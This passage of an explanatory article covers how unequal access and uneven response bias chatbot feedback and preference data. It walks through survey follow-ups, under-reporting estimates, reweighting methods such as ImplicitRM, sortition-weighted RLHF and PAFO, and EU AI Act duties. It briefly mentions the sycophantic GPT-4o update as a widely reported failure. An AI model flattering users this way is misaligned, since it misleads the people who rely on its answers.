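A team can also ask users for ratings instead of waiting for them to volunteer. It should choose them at random from a list of everyone who used the service over a fixed period, because a pop-up shown to whoever is online will reach heavy users more often. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes this problem in a product survey that sampled people active in a given month, although the researchers wanted to learn about everyone active over six months.

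Many of the chosen users will not answer. The error this causes depends on how many are silent and how different they are:

population average − respondents' average = share who did not respond × (non-respondents' average − respondents' average)

The team knows everything in this formula except the two averages that involve non-respondents. The classical solution is to choose some of the non-respondents at random and make a much greater effort to reach them. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz published this method in 1946, using interviews to follow up mailed questionnaires. A chatbot company could phone people or pay them to respond.

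Suppose a company asks 1,000 random users whether their last conversation helped. Of the 300 who reply, 270 (90%) say yes. The company then picks 100 of the 700 non-respondents at random and persuades all of them to answer, and 60 say yes. The estimate for all users is

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60% = 69%

Averaging all 400 replies equally would give 82.5%, which is too high because each person in the follow-up represents seven non-respondents. The 69% estimate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, mostly because the follow-up is small.

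The follow-up needs to reach nearly everyone selected for it. If 30 of the 100 still refuse and 42 of the other 70 say yes, the true figure for the sample could be from about 56% to 77%, ignoring the follow-up's random error. That is still much narrower than the range without a follow-up, which would be 27% to 97%.

The company can now check its volunteered ratings. Suppose the service had 100,000 conversations and collected 500 thumbs up and 500 thumbs down. If 69% of the conversations helped, satisfied users responded about 0.7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 1.6% of the time, which made dissatisfied users about 2.2 times as likely to respond. The company can repeat the calculation for each language or topic that has a large enough sample.

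The survey and the thumbs ratings can be compared only if they use the same unit. Thumbs ratings come from conversations, but if the company samples people for the survey, someone with one conversation counts as much as someone with a hundred. The company could fix this by sampling conversations and asking about each one. People may also give more polite answers to an interviewer than they would by clicking a button, or may have forgotten the conversation by the time of the call.

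Even a perfect follow-up of account holders misses people who never used the service, such as those who have no internet access, can't pay or have never heard of the product. It may also miss people who gave up before the period began. To learn about these people, the company would have to sample the wider population, for example by post, as Ipsos did for its vaccine survey.

### Repeat reports of the same problem

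A team can sometimes estimate how readily people report problems without knowing how many problems there are. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, did this for 311, the service New Yorkers use to report problems such as fallen trees. A neighbourhood with few reports might have few fallen trees, or its residents might rarely report them. They proved that it is impossible to tell these explanations apart from first reports alone.

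But several people often report the same tree. The first report shows that the problem exists, and the speed at which further reports arrive shows how readily people report it. The basic estimate is

reporting rate = number of further reports / total time observed

The observation period for each tree starts at its first report and ends when the city inspects the tree or after a fixed limit. Suppose a neighbourhood has 10 fallen trees, each observed for 10 days, and residents send 20 further reports in that time. The rate is 20/100, or 0.2 reports per tree per day. If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, the average wait between a tree falling and its first report is 1/0.2, or 5 days. With 5 further reports instead of 20, the average wait would be 20 days.

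Liu and colleagues applied a more detailed version to 223,416 requests about street trees between 2017 and 2020. It took account of the type of problem, the tree's condition and the risk an inspector assigned to it. The estimated average delays before the first report were about twice as long in Queens as in Manhattan:

| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, high risk | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
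| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Some smaller areas reported problems three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes and with larger shares of white residents and college graduates, and differences in population density did not explain this. Chicago had similar gaps between neighbourhoods, although some of the demographic links differed.

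Counting reported problems alone would have been misleading. Across small areas of New York, the number of reported problems per tree was slightly negatively correlated with the estimated reporting rate. Sending crews to the areas with the most reports would not have corrected for slow reporting.

The method worked reasonably well when the researchers tested it on storms, where they knew roughly when the trees fell. The delays in days are less certain than the ratios between boroughs. To fit the data, the researchers had to assume that about two-thirds of problems would get no further reports during the observation period, whatever the usual reporting rate, and the delays in the table don't account for this. The method also can't use trees that nobody reported, so the researchers had to assume that people would report them at the same rate as similar trees.

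A more basic limit is that the method needs several people who can see the same problem and report it independently. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat. Most chatbot conversations are private in this sense because only one user sees each answer.

Comparing complaint rates between groups could work for failures that many users share, such as a software bug or a wrong answer that a search engine shows to everyone who types the same question. Suppose that after the first complaint, 1,000 more people see a wrong answer in English and 1,000 see its Hindi translation. If 20 of the English readers and 5 of the Hindi readers complain, English readers are four times as likely to report it. The team would have to remove repeat complaints from the same person and exclude cases where one user's viral post prompted others to complain.

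### Groups that appear too often in complaints

If each complaint is about a different experience, a team can still compare who complains with who uses the system. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, developed a test that flags a group when its share of the reports is much larger than its share of the people affected by the system. The ratio of the two shares has two parts:

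share of reports / share of people = relative risk of harm × relative reporting

Relative reporting is the number of reports per case of harm in a group, divided by the same figure for all users. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and files 17.5% of reports, a ratio of 1.75. If the team assumes that the group's relative reporting is at most 1.25, then the group's risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

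The test runs continuously as reports arrive. Checking many groups repeatedly would normally produce false alarms, so the method requires more evidence before flagging a group, which keeps the chance of ever flagging one wrongly below a set limit. This guarantee covers only whether a group is over-represented in the reports, and concluding that the group suffers more harm still depends on the assumption about reporting.

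The researchers tried the method on real reports of myocarditis (heart inflammation) after Covid vaccination in the United States. One version would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men had a higher risk. But the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, which made this easier than finding an unknown problem.

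They also tested it on mortgage applications, looking for groups whose members were often refused a loan despite having healthy finances. No reports existed, so they simulated who would complain. On average, the first group flagged usually had about 1.5 to 2 times the average risk. But in one version, where people with worse finances were the most likely to complain, the groups flagged by the fastest test had, on average, only 1.05 times the average risk.

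The assumption protects against groups that report too much, but unequal access usually causes groups to report too little. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and suffers harm twice as often as average, but reports each case only 40% as readily. Its share of the reports will be 10% × 2 × 0.4, or 8%. The test will not flag the group, because 8% is less than its share of users. So a team should not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a group is doing well.

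*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to handle uneven reporting. A team can accept the reports as they are, assume a limit on how much reporting rates vary, or collect outside information, for example by verifying some reports. A team needs outside information to check whether an assumed limit is right.

They also warn against relying on social media for this. Complaints about the sycophantic GPT-4o update spread quickly because the problem affected many kinds of users and made for funny or alarming posts. A failure that affects a small group in a dull way is unlikely to go viral. A purpose-built tool can catch some of these failures. In 2021 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that non-English speakers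 had the worst experience. But volunteers had to install the extension, so they were a self-selected group too.

### Documenting the results

Later users of a dataset need the results of these checks, including how many people were invited and how many did not respond. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching a *data bias profile* to a dataset, which measures how well the dataset represents each group, how biased its labels are and how easily its other inputs reveal group membership.

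One study compared the effects of missing people and biased labels by deliberately damaging seven datasets. The researchers removed some or all members of a disadvantaged group, or changed some of the group's positive labels to negative, then tested the trained models on undamaged data. Missing people caused less discrimination than researchers usually assume. Biased labels were more harmful, especially when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. The experiments treat the original labels as correct, so they show the effect of added bias but not how much bias the datasets already had.

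The profile is a proof of concept, and its measurements use only the dataset itself. This makes it easy to produce, but without further assumptions it can't show whether a label is biased. The clinic's files would look the same if group B really were healthier. A profile for preference data should therefore also include any comparison with an outside measure, or state that nobody has made one.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires some of this work from providers who train high-risk AI systems on data. These systems include many medical devices and systems for recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Providers must document where their data came from and what they assume it measures. They must also look for gaps in the data, and for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct both.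 The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

The rule about assumptions is especially relevant to access because a provider that uses costs or clicks to represent need would have to state that assumption. But the Act gives no method for testing it, and Ceccon and colleagues note that the Act leaves developers to decide how much checking is enough.

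As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most of the high-risk uses it lists, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. Providers should therefore take their deadline from the current consolidated text, not the 2024 version.

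A company that trains a general-purpose model has separate duties under the Act, and Article 10 covers its preference data only if the data helps to train a high-risk system. The article would normally apply to a chatbot sold for ranking job applicants, but not to one that chats about films.

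## Tests of methods that adjust for unequal access

A team that finds signs of unequal access in its data can reweight the existing records, estimate what the missing ones would have shown, or collect new labels. Most tests of these methods begin with a complete dataset. The researchers hide or distort some of the labels, then compare the corrected result with the known answer. But the researchers also decide how the simulated users respond, so a method may do well partly because those users fit its assumptions.

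### Correcting ratings by topic

Suppose a chatbot gives 9,000 answers about recipes, of which 90% are good, and 1,000 about coding, of which 50% are good. Users rate 1% of the recipe answers and 9% of the coding answers, so each topic gets 90 ratings. The ratings are 70% positive on average, although 86% of all the answers are good. Post-stratification corrects this by averaging the topics' rates by each topic's share of the answers:

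0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%

This works only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond within each topic. If dissatisfied users were twice as likely to respond, about 82% of the recipe ratings and 33% of the coding ratings would be positive, and the calculation would give 77%.

Morandi and Viswanathan try to correct for both problems. Their program converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups conversations with similar numbers into topics. For each topic, a statistical model estimates the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users, and the ratio of dissatisfied users' response rate to that of satisfied users. The model pulls its estimates for topics with few ratings towards the average. The program then averages the estimated shares of good answers, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations.

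The ratings alone cannot determine all three, so the model uses *priors*, ranges of plausible values that a statistician chooses before fitting the model. One prior puts satisfied users' response rate at around 7%, and the other puts dissatisfied users' rate at around 2.5 times that. Both ranges are wide, and the model has no such information about quality.

The test used 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. The researchers counted a score of at least 7 out of 10 as good, which made 62.5% of the answers good. They then simulated users who rated some answers. In each topic, dissatisfied users were more likely to respond by a factor drawn at random between 1 and a set maximum. The errors, in percentage points, were:

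| Maximum factor | Plain average | Topic weights only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the plain average was off by 25 to 43 points, but in the detailed results its error was only 2.5 points when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond. In that case the full method did worse than no correction, because it adjusted for a difference in response rates that didn't exist. When the difference was large, the full method was much better than the alternatives. At a maximum factor of 10, four versions without the informative priors missed the true quality by 22 to 33 points, including one with the same structure as the full method.

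The priors suited this test well. The simulated response rates of satisfied users ranged from 2% to 12% and averaged 7%, the centre of the prior. At the main setting, users rated about 17% of the answers, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers cite for real products.

For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the counts of thumbs up and thumbs down, on the assumption that about half of the answers are good. This is close to circular. The earlier equations for thumbs ratings give

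q/(1 − q) = (thumbs up / thumbs down) × (b/a)

where q is the share of good answers and b/a is how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to respond. If q is 50%, b/a must equal thumbs down divided by thumbs up. Putting that ratio back into the equation gives a q of 50% again, whatever the counts were.

The researchers argue that a wrong guess does little harm if the true quality is between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for a commercial product. Yet for the deployed system they cite, with 34% positive feedback, their shortcut would put b/a at about 1.9 instead of between nine and ten. Wide priors allow for such errors but make the answer less precise. In 50 simulation runs, the method's 95% interval always contained the true quality but was typically 40 percentage points wide. A developer could rarely use such an interval to tell whether a new version of a chatbot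 was better than the old one.

A developer also cannot choose between corrections by checking which one predicts the ratings best. Topic weights alone predicted the ratings almost as well as the full method, but missed the true quality by 26 points. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend checking the result against a small set of conversations that people have judged separately. If those conversations are a random sample, the developer could also use them in place of the guess about response rates.

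Grouping the answers into topics creates a separate access problem. The researchers left out the 49% of answers that the program could not place in any topic. If people with unusual needs ask unusual questions, this exclusion may remove them from the estimate even when they leave ratings.

### Learning from clicks and copies

Many users who never rate an answer still copy or share it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, train a reward model on such actions with a method called ImplicitRM. They assume that the log records a copy exactly when the user both likes the answer and usually acts on answers of that kind. For example, people might copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy part of a casual chat, even one they enjoy.

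This divides the answers into four groups, only one of which produces a copy. Suppose the model thinks there is an 80% chance that a user likes a certain answer and a 25% chance that they would act on one they liked. If the log shows no copy, the probabilities of the groups are:

| Group | Liked the answer | Would act | Probability without a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | 0% |
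| Negative and active | No | Yes | 6% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | 75% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | 19% |

With p for the probability of liking the answer and t for the probability of acting, the probability that the user liked an uncopied answer is

w = p(1 − t) / (1 − p × t)

The reward model then treats the answer as 75% of a liked example and 25% of a disliked one. A copied answer counts as fully liked, so its w is 1. The penalty for each answer is

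loss = −w × log(p) − (1 − w) × log(1 − p)

A second model learns t in the same way. Training adjusts both models, recalculates the groups' probabilities and repeats. The aim is to make the observed pattern of copies as probable as possible (maximum likelihood). Liang and colleagues' recommender inferred in a similar way whether people had seen a song.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, meaning that on average it equals the loss a developer would calculate from users' true preferences. This is because w is then the true probability that the user liked the answer, given the log.

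But the log cannot show whether the condition holds, because the copy rate gives only p × t, just as the click rate gives only exposure times relevance. A copy rate of 20% fits a p of 80% and a t of 25% as well as it fits a p of 40% and a t of 50%. Retraining would not reveal which pair is wrong, because each pair leads back to the same p. Under the first pair, the 20% of answers that were copied count as fully liked and the other 80% count as 75% liked, which gives a p of 80% again. Under the second, uncopied answers count as 25% liked, which gives 40% again. The pair that training settles on may therefore depend on the starting values or the design of the models.

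A developer could break the tie with outside information, for example by asking a random sample of users whether they liked answers they hadn't copied. Their responses would give an estimate of p for each kind of answer, and therefore of t.

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets with complete labels for helpfulness, overall quality or harm. They simulated which labels would appear as copies, and measured how much of the variation in the true labels each reward model explained. A simple model that counted every missing copy as dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55%. ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79%, and the best of the other methods on each dataset explained 28%, 48% and 75%. Most of the gain came from not counting missing copies as dislike, and several older methods don't count them that way either. ImplicitRM had the lowest error on all three datasets when large mistakes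 counted extra, but another method had a lower average error on two of them.

The reward models were also used to train chatbots. On a standard test of harmful requests, a 7-billion-parameter model had a safety score of 84% when trained with the simple reward model, 91% with the best alternative, and 93% with ImplicitRM.

These results do not settle the doubt about the condition, because the simulation left out the difference in habits that the method is meant to handle. The chance of acting depended on whether the answer was good, not on whether the user had asked a factual question or was just chatting. Wang and colleagues also assume that a copy always means approval, but a user might copy an answer to show someone how bad it is.

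### Choosing raters by lottery

When the problem is who supplies the ratings, a developer can change how much weight each person's ratings get. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) borrow a method from citizens' assemblies. Organisers often start with a pool of volunteers and use a lottery with quotas, known as *sortition*, to pick a group that resembles the public.

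The researchers applied this to 1,394 raters from PRISM, whose scores they turned into 57,750 comparisons. They set quotas from US population figures for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas to within 10% of each target had 145 members. Many panels of that size were possible, so the lottery gave each one a probability. It made the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Raters with the same recorded characteristics had the same chance.

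The "hard" version of the method draws one panel and trains only on its 5,737 comparisons. It averages the training loss over each member's comparisons, then over members, so someone who supplied 100 comparisons has no more influence than someone who supplied 10. The "soft" version keeps all the raters but weights each one by their chance of selection, so a rater with a 40% chance counts four times as much as one with a 10% chance.

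The two versions are closely related. Let πᵢ be rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ the average loss on that rater's comparisons. Averaged over all possible panels, the hard version's loss is

(1/145) × sum of πᵢ × Lᵢ

because each rater is on the panel a fraction πᵢ of the time. This is exactly the soft version's loss, since the chances of selection add up to 145.

Sana and colleagues tested the models against a 75-clause constitution for chatbots, which an earlier project had drawn up from the proposals and votes of about 1,000 American adults. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the hard version beat a model given ordinary training on all the comparisons 61.8% of the time, and the soft version beat it 52.0% of the time. The hard version also beat a model trained on PRISM's own representative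 American sample, which had 230 raters in this dataset, 57.6% of the time.

Representation alone does not easily explain the difference between the hard and soft versions, because both aim at the same population. The researchers trained every model for the same number of steps, so the hard version was trained on each of its comparisons about ten times as often as the full-data model was. They retrained it for fewer steps to make the overall changes to the models more equal, and the ranking stayed the same. But the main results come from a single panel, whose members may have suited the test.

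Even the soft version's small gain may have little to do with demographics. Ordinary training counted every comparison equally, so raters who made more comparisons had more influence. The soft version removed that extra influence and also weighted raters by demographics. A developer could stop prolific raters from having more influence without collecting any personal information.

### Whether demographics can stand in for views or needs

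Demographic weighting assumes that the people who took part resemble the members of their group who did not. Suppose half of a population is under 50. If 20% of the younger half and 60% of the older half want a chatbot to explain things step by step, the overall figure is 40%. A company recruits 80 younger raters and 20 older ones, but the older people who sign up are mostly confident computer users, and only 20% of these older raters want step-by-step explanations. The ratings would show 20% both before and after weighting. Weighting would raise the older raters' share to half, but it would not add the views of the older people who did not sign up.

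The Census Bureau's weighted vaccine survey probably had a similar problem, and in preference data the raters' enthusiasm for AI could cause it too.

The American panel can match the US population's demographics and still represent Americans poorly. Only 56 of its 145 members took part in PRISM from the United States, and another 27 were in the UK, because the researchers selected from the whole pool to make the quotas easier to meet. A British rater can take the place of an American of the same age and religion, though the two may disagree about guns or health care. The quotas also apply to one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right numbers of older people and Hispanic people without including any older Hispanic people.

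Sana and colleagues accept that quotas are "imperfect proxies for values", but part of their case for sortition is that it is fair and transparent. A company has to weight its raters somehow, and weights based on the population are easier to defend in public than equal weights for whoever signed up. Population weights should also bring the results closer to the public's views if those views vary with age or religion and the participants are fairly typical of their groups.

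A panel that matches the population can still vote to leave out information that some people need. In the college-admissions example, a panel with the right share of low-income members would vote four to one against mentioning the Pell Grant.

### Protecting users with uncommon preferences

A reward model that gives an answer the same score for every user can't match everyone's preferences when people want different things. A *personalised* reward model also uses information about the user, such as their past choices, so it can score the same answer differently for different people. In principle, it can learn what a minority wants without changing its scores for the majority. But Zhao, Ni and colleagues found that existing personalised models were still less accurate for users with uncommon preferences, whose examples made up little of the training data. Their paper, *PAFO* (2026), describes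 a method for raising the minority's accuracy without lowering the majority's.

PAFO first trains a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons. It then makes a copy for each minority group and trains each copy further on that group's comparisons alone. These models act as teachers for a final model, the student. For each comparison, the student learns from both the user's choice and the probability that the relevant group's teacher gave to that choice. The developer needs to know each user's group during training, but the student does not need this information afterwards.

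The researchers used two datasets with simulated users. In PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences were shared least by the others. In DSP, users preferred one of five writing styles, and three of these styles had only 5% of the users each. The table shows how often each model predicted the user's choice correctly:

| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
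|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, with extra weight for minorities | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On DSP, the standard model's accuracy for minorities was far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it kept predicting the majority's choice. PAFO raised accuracy for minorities by 43 points with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority. Most of that gain came from personalisation. Compared with the personalised model it was built on, PAFO added about 5 points for minorities on each dataset. On PersonalLLM, the minority was 15 users with 20 test comparisons each, so the improvement amounts to 14 comparisons out of 300.

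Simply giving minority examples more weight added about 3 points for minorities. The majority lost 2 points on DSP but none on PersonalLLM, so reweighting does not always involve a trade-off.

The tests are better evidence about rare preferences than about unequal access. Every simulated user supplied 20 training comparisons, so the tests did not include users who supplied none or far more than others. The method also depends on these comparisons, because a teacher cannot learn a group's preferences from members who recorded no choices. Zhao and colleagues add that real preferences can change over time, while their simulated users' preferences stayed fixed.

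### Weighting data towards a chosen target

A developer can also decide what the model should be good at and use a program to find which training examples help. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, do this with a small set of trusted comparisons, called the target. They first give every training example the same weight and train a reward model. They then calculate how the finished model's performance on the target would change if each example counted slightly more. They increase the weight of examples that help, reduce the weight of those that hurt, and repeat the process.

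The main test for this purpose used 155,577 votes from Chatbot Arena as training data and 6,796 comparisons of answers in science, mathematics and coding as the target. Qualified annotators had judged some of these comparisons, and others had answers that could be checked. Weighting cut the loss on a separate set of such comparisons from 0.663 to 0.557. A model would get the same losses by always giving the better answer a probability of about 52% and 57%, respectively, so the model trained without weighting had learned very little from the ordinary votes about judging technical answers.

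The method also usually undid the damage when researchers mixed in votes from suspected bots. It could work with a small target. Given a fixed number of technical comparisons, using 250 as the target and adding the rest to the training data worked better than using them all as the target or all as training data. A weighting rule learned with a small model also improved larger ones, which reduces the compute needed to apply the method.

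A developer could apply the study's method to unequal access, which the study did not address, by using a target that comes from people whom the main dataset under-represents. A few hundred comparisons from Hindi speakers, for instance, might show which existing votes are useful for them. The target could also be a direct measure of need, such as whether eligible applicants received a benefit after using the chatbot, if the developer could turn it into a suitable loss.

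The result then depends on the target. If a company used ratings from its most active customers as the target, the method would give more weight to examples that please those customers and less to the rest. Driss and colleagues measured the gains from technical weighting on technical questions, so their results do not show what other users might lose. The loss could be large. In the PAFO experiments, training a personalised model further on minority data alone raised minority accuracy on DSP from 69.7% to 82.7%, but lowered majority accuracy from 78.4% to 49.4%. A developer should therefore test the weighted model on every group it will serve, not only on the target.

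### Choosing which labels to collect

The usual remedy for a model that does badly for some group is to collect more data. *Active learning* makes this cheaper by choosing which examples to label next, often those the model is least sure about. For fairness, some versions also choose examples that should reduce the difference in accuracy between groups. They measure that difference with the existing labels, so the measurement can be wrong if those labels are biased.

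Li and colleagues tested this on American census data from 1994. The recorded label was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which was true of about a third of men and a tenth of women. The researchers imagined that a developer was using income as a proxy for something else, such as the pay people's skills deserved. They simulated the label the developer really wanted by changing randomly chosen women's labels from "no" to "yes" until the rates for men and women were equal.

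The experiment started with ten labelled people and added up to 200 more, one at a time. The model was more accurate for women when judged by recorded income, and a fairness-aware method gradually reduced the difference. But the model was less accurate for women when judged by the simulated true label, and that difference grew as it collected more data.

A simplified example shows how the labels can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose 30 of 100 men have a "yes" label, and the model is right about 80 of the men. Only 10 of 100 women have a "yes" label, although 30 should. If the model predicts "no" for every woman, it is right about 90 of them according to the records, but only 70 in truth. The model appears to be 10 points more accurate for women than for men when it is actually 10 points less accurate. A program that collects more examples from the group with the lower measured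 accuracy would therefore collect them from men.

The researchers found the same pattern with 1,471 tweets, some in African American English. About ten workers had labelled each tweet as offensive or not. For each tweet, the researchers used the label from the worker whose accuracy differed most between dialects, and compared the results with more carefully collected labels. More labels appeared to close the gap between dialects but actually widened it. This was a deliberate worst case, since most projects would not rely on the most biased worker every time, but it shows that the problem can occur with real people's labels as well as simulated changes.

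Targeted recruitment helps when a group has too few labels and the new ones measure the right thing, as in the speech-recognition example. A chatbot company with few comparisons of Hindi answers can also pay Hindi speakers to make more, but this helps only if the answers they compare differ in ways that matter to them.

When the label depends on access, improving the label helps far more than adding records. In the clinic example, testing 500 randomly chosen members of group B would find about 100 in need, giving an estimate of 20% with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. No number of extra files would correct the recorded 8%. If testing is impossible, outside figures can sometimes correct the existing label, as they did for undiagnosed diabetes.

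A team often has to recruit more people from group B and also test them. If it records only whether the new recruits have visited the clinic, it will still be measuring access instead of need, and testing only people who already visit will give accurate results for the wrong sample.

### People who are not in the data

A weighted average uses only the answers of people who left records, so changing the weights can make some of those people count more but cannot add the answers of people who left none.

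Suppose 900 of 1,000 people use a chatbot and the other 100 cannot afford it. Among the users, 60% prefer short answers. If none of the other 100 do, then 54% of the 1,000 people prefer short answers, and if all of them do, the share is 64%. The company's records are identical in both cases, so any method of weighting them gives the same estimate, which must be wrong in at least one case.

Inverse propensity weighting fails here because it divides by the propensity, which is zero for people without access. Weighting by demographics avoids that division but requires assuming that users agree with people of the same age or income who have no access. This assumption may be reasonable for the length of answers, but much less so for questions about why people do not use the service.

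Testing an adjustment for unequal access requires contact with the people missing from the data, or outside information about them. The table lists the methods that suit each kind of failure and what each one requires.

| Failure | Methods that can help | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: people never use the service or join the rater pool | Recruitment or surveys outside the current pool | A way to contact them |
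| Reach: a group supplies too few raters | Quotas, rater weights or PAFO | Participants who resemble the rest of their group |
| Exposure: a system rarely shows some items | Inverse propensity weighting | Correct probabilities of exposure, none of them zero |
| Exposure: people never see a suitable option | Random showings or more varied answers | New responses |
| Response: some topics get more ratings | Topic weights | Equal response from satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic |
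| Response: dissatisfied users rate more often | A random survey, or priors on response rates | Replies from nearly everyone, or a good outside estimate |
| Response: satisfied users leave no click or copy | ImplicitRM | Outside evidence of how often they act |
| Response: a few people supply most labels | Equal weight per person | A stable identifier for each person |
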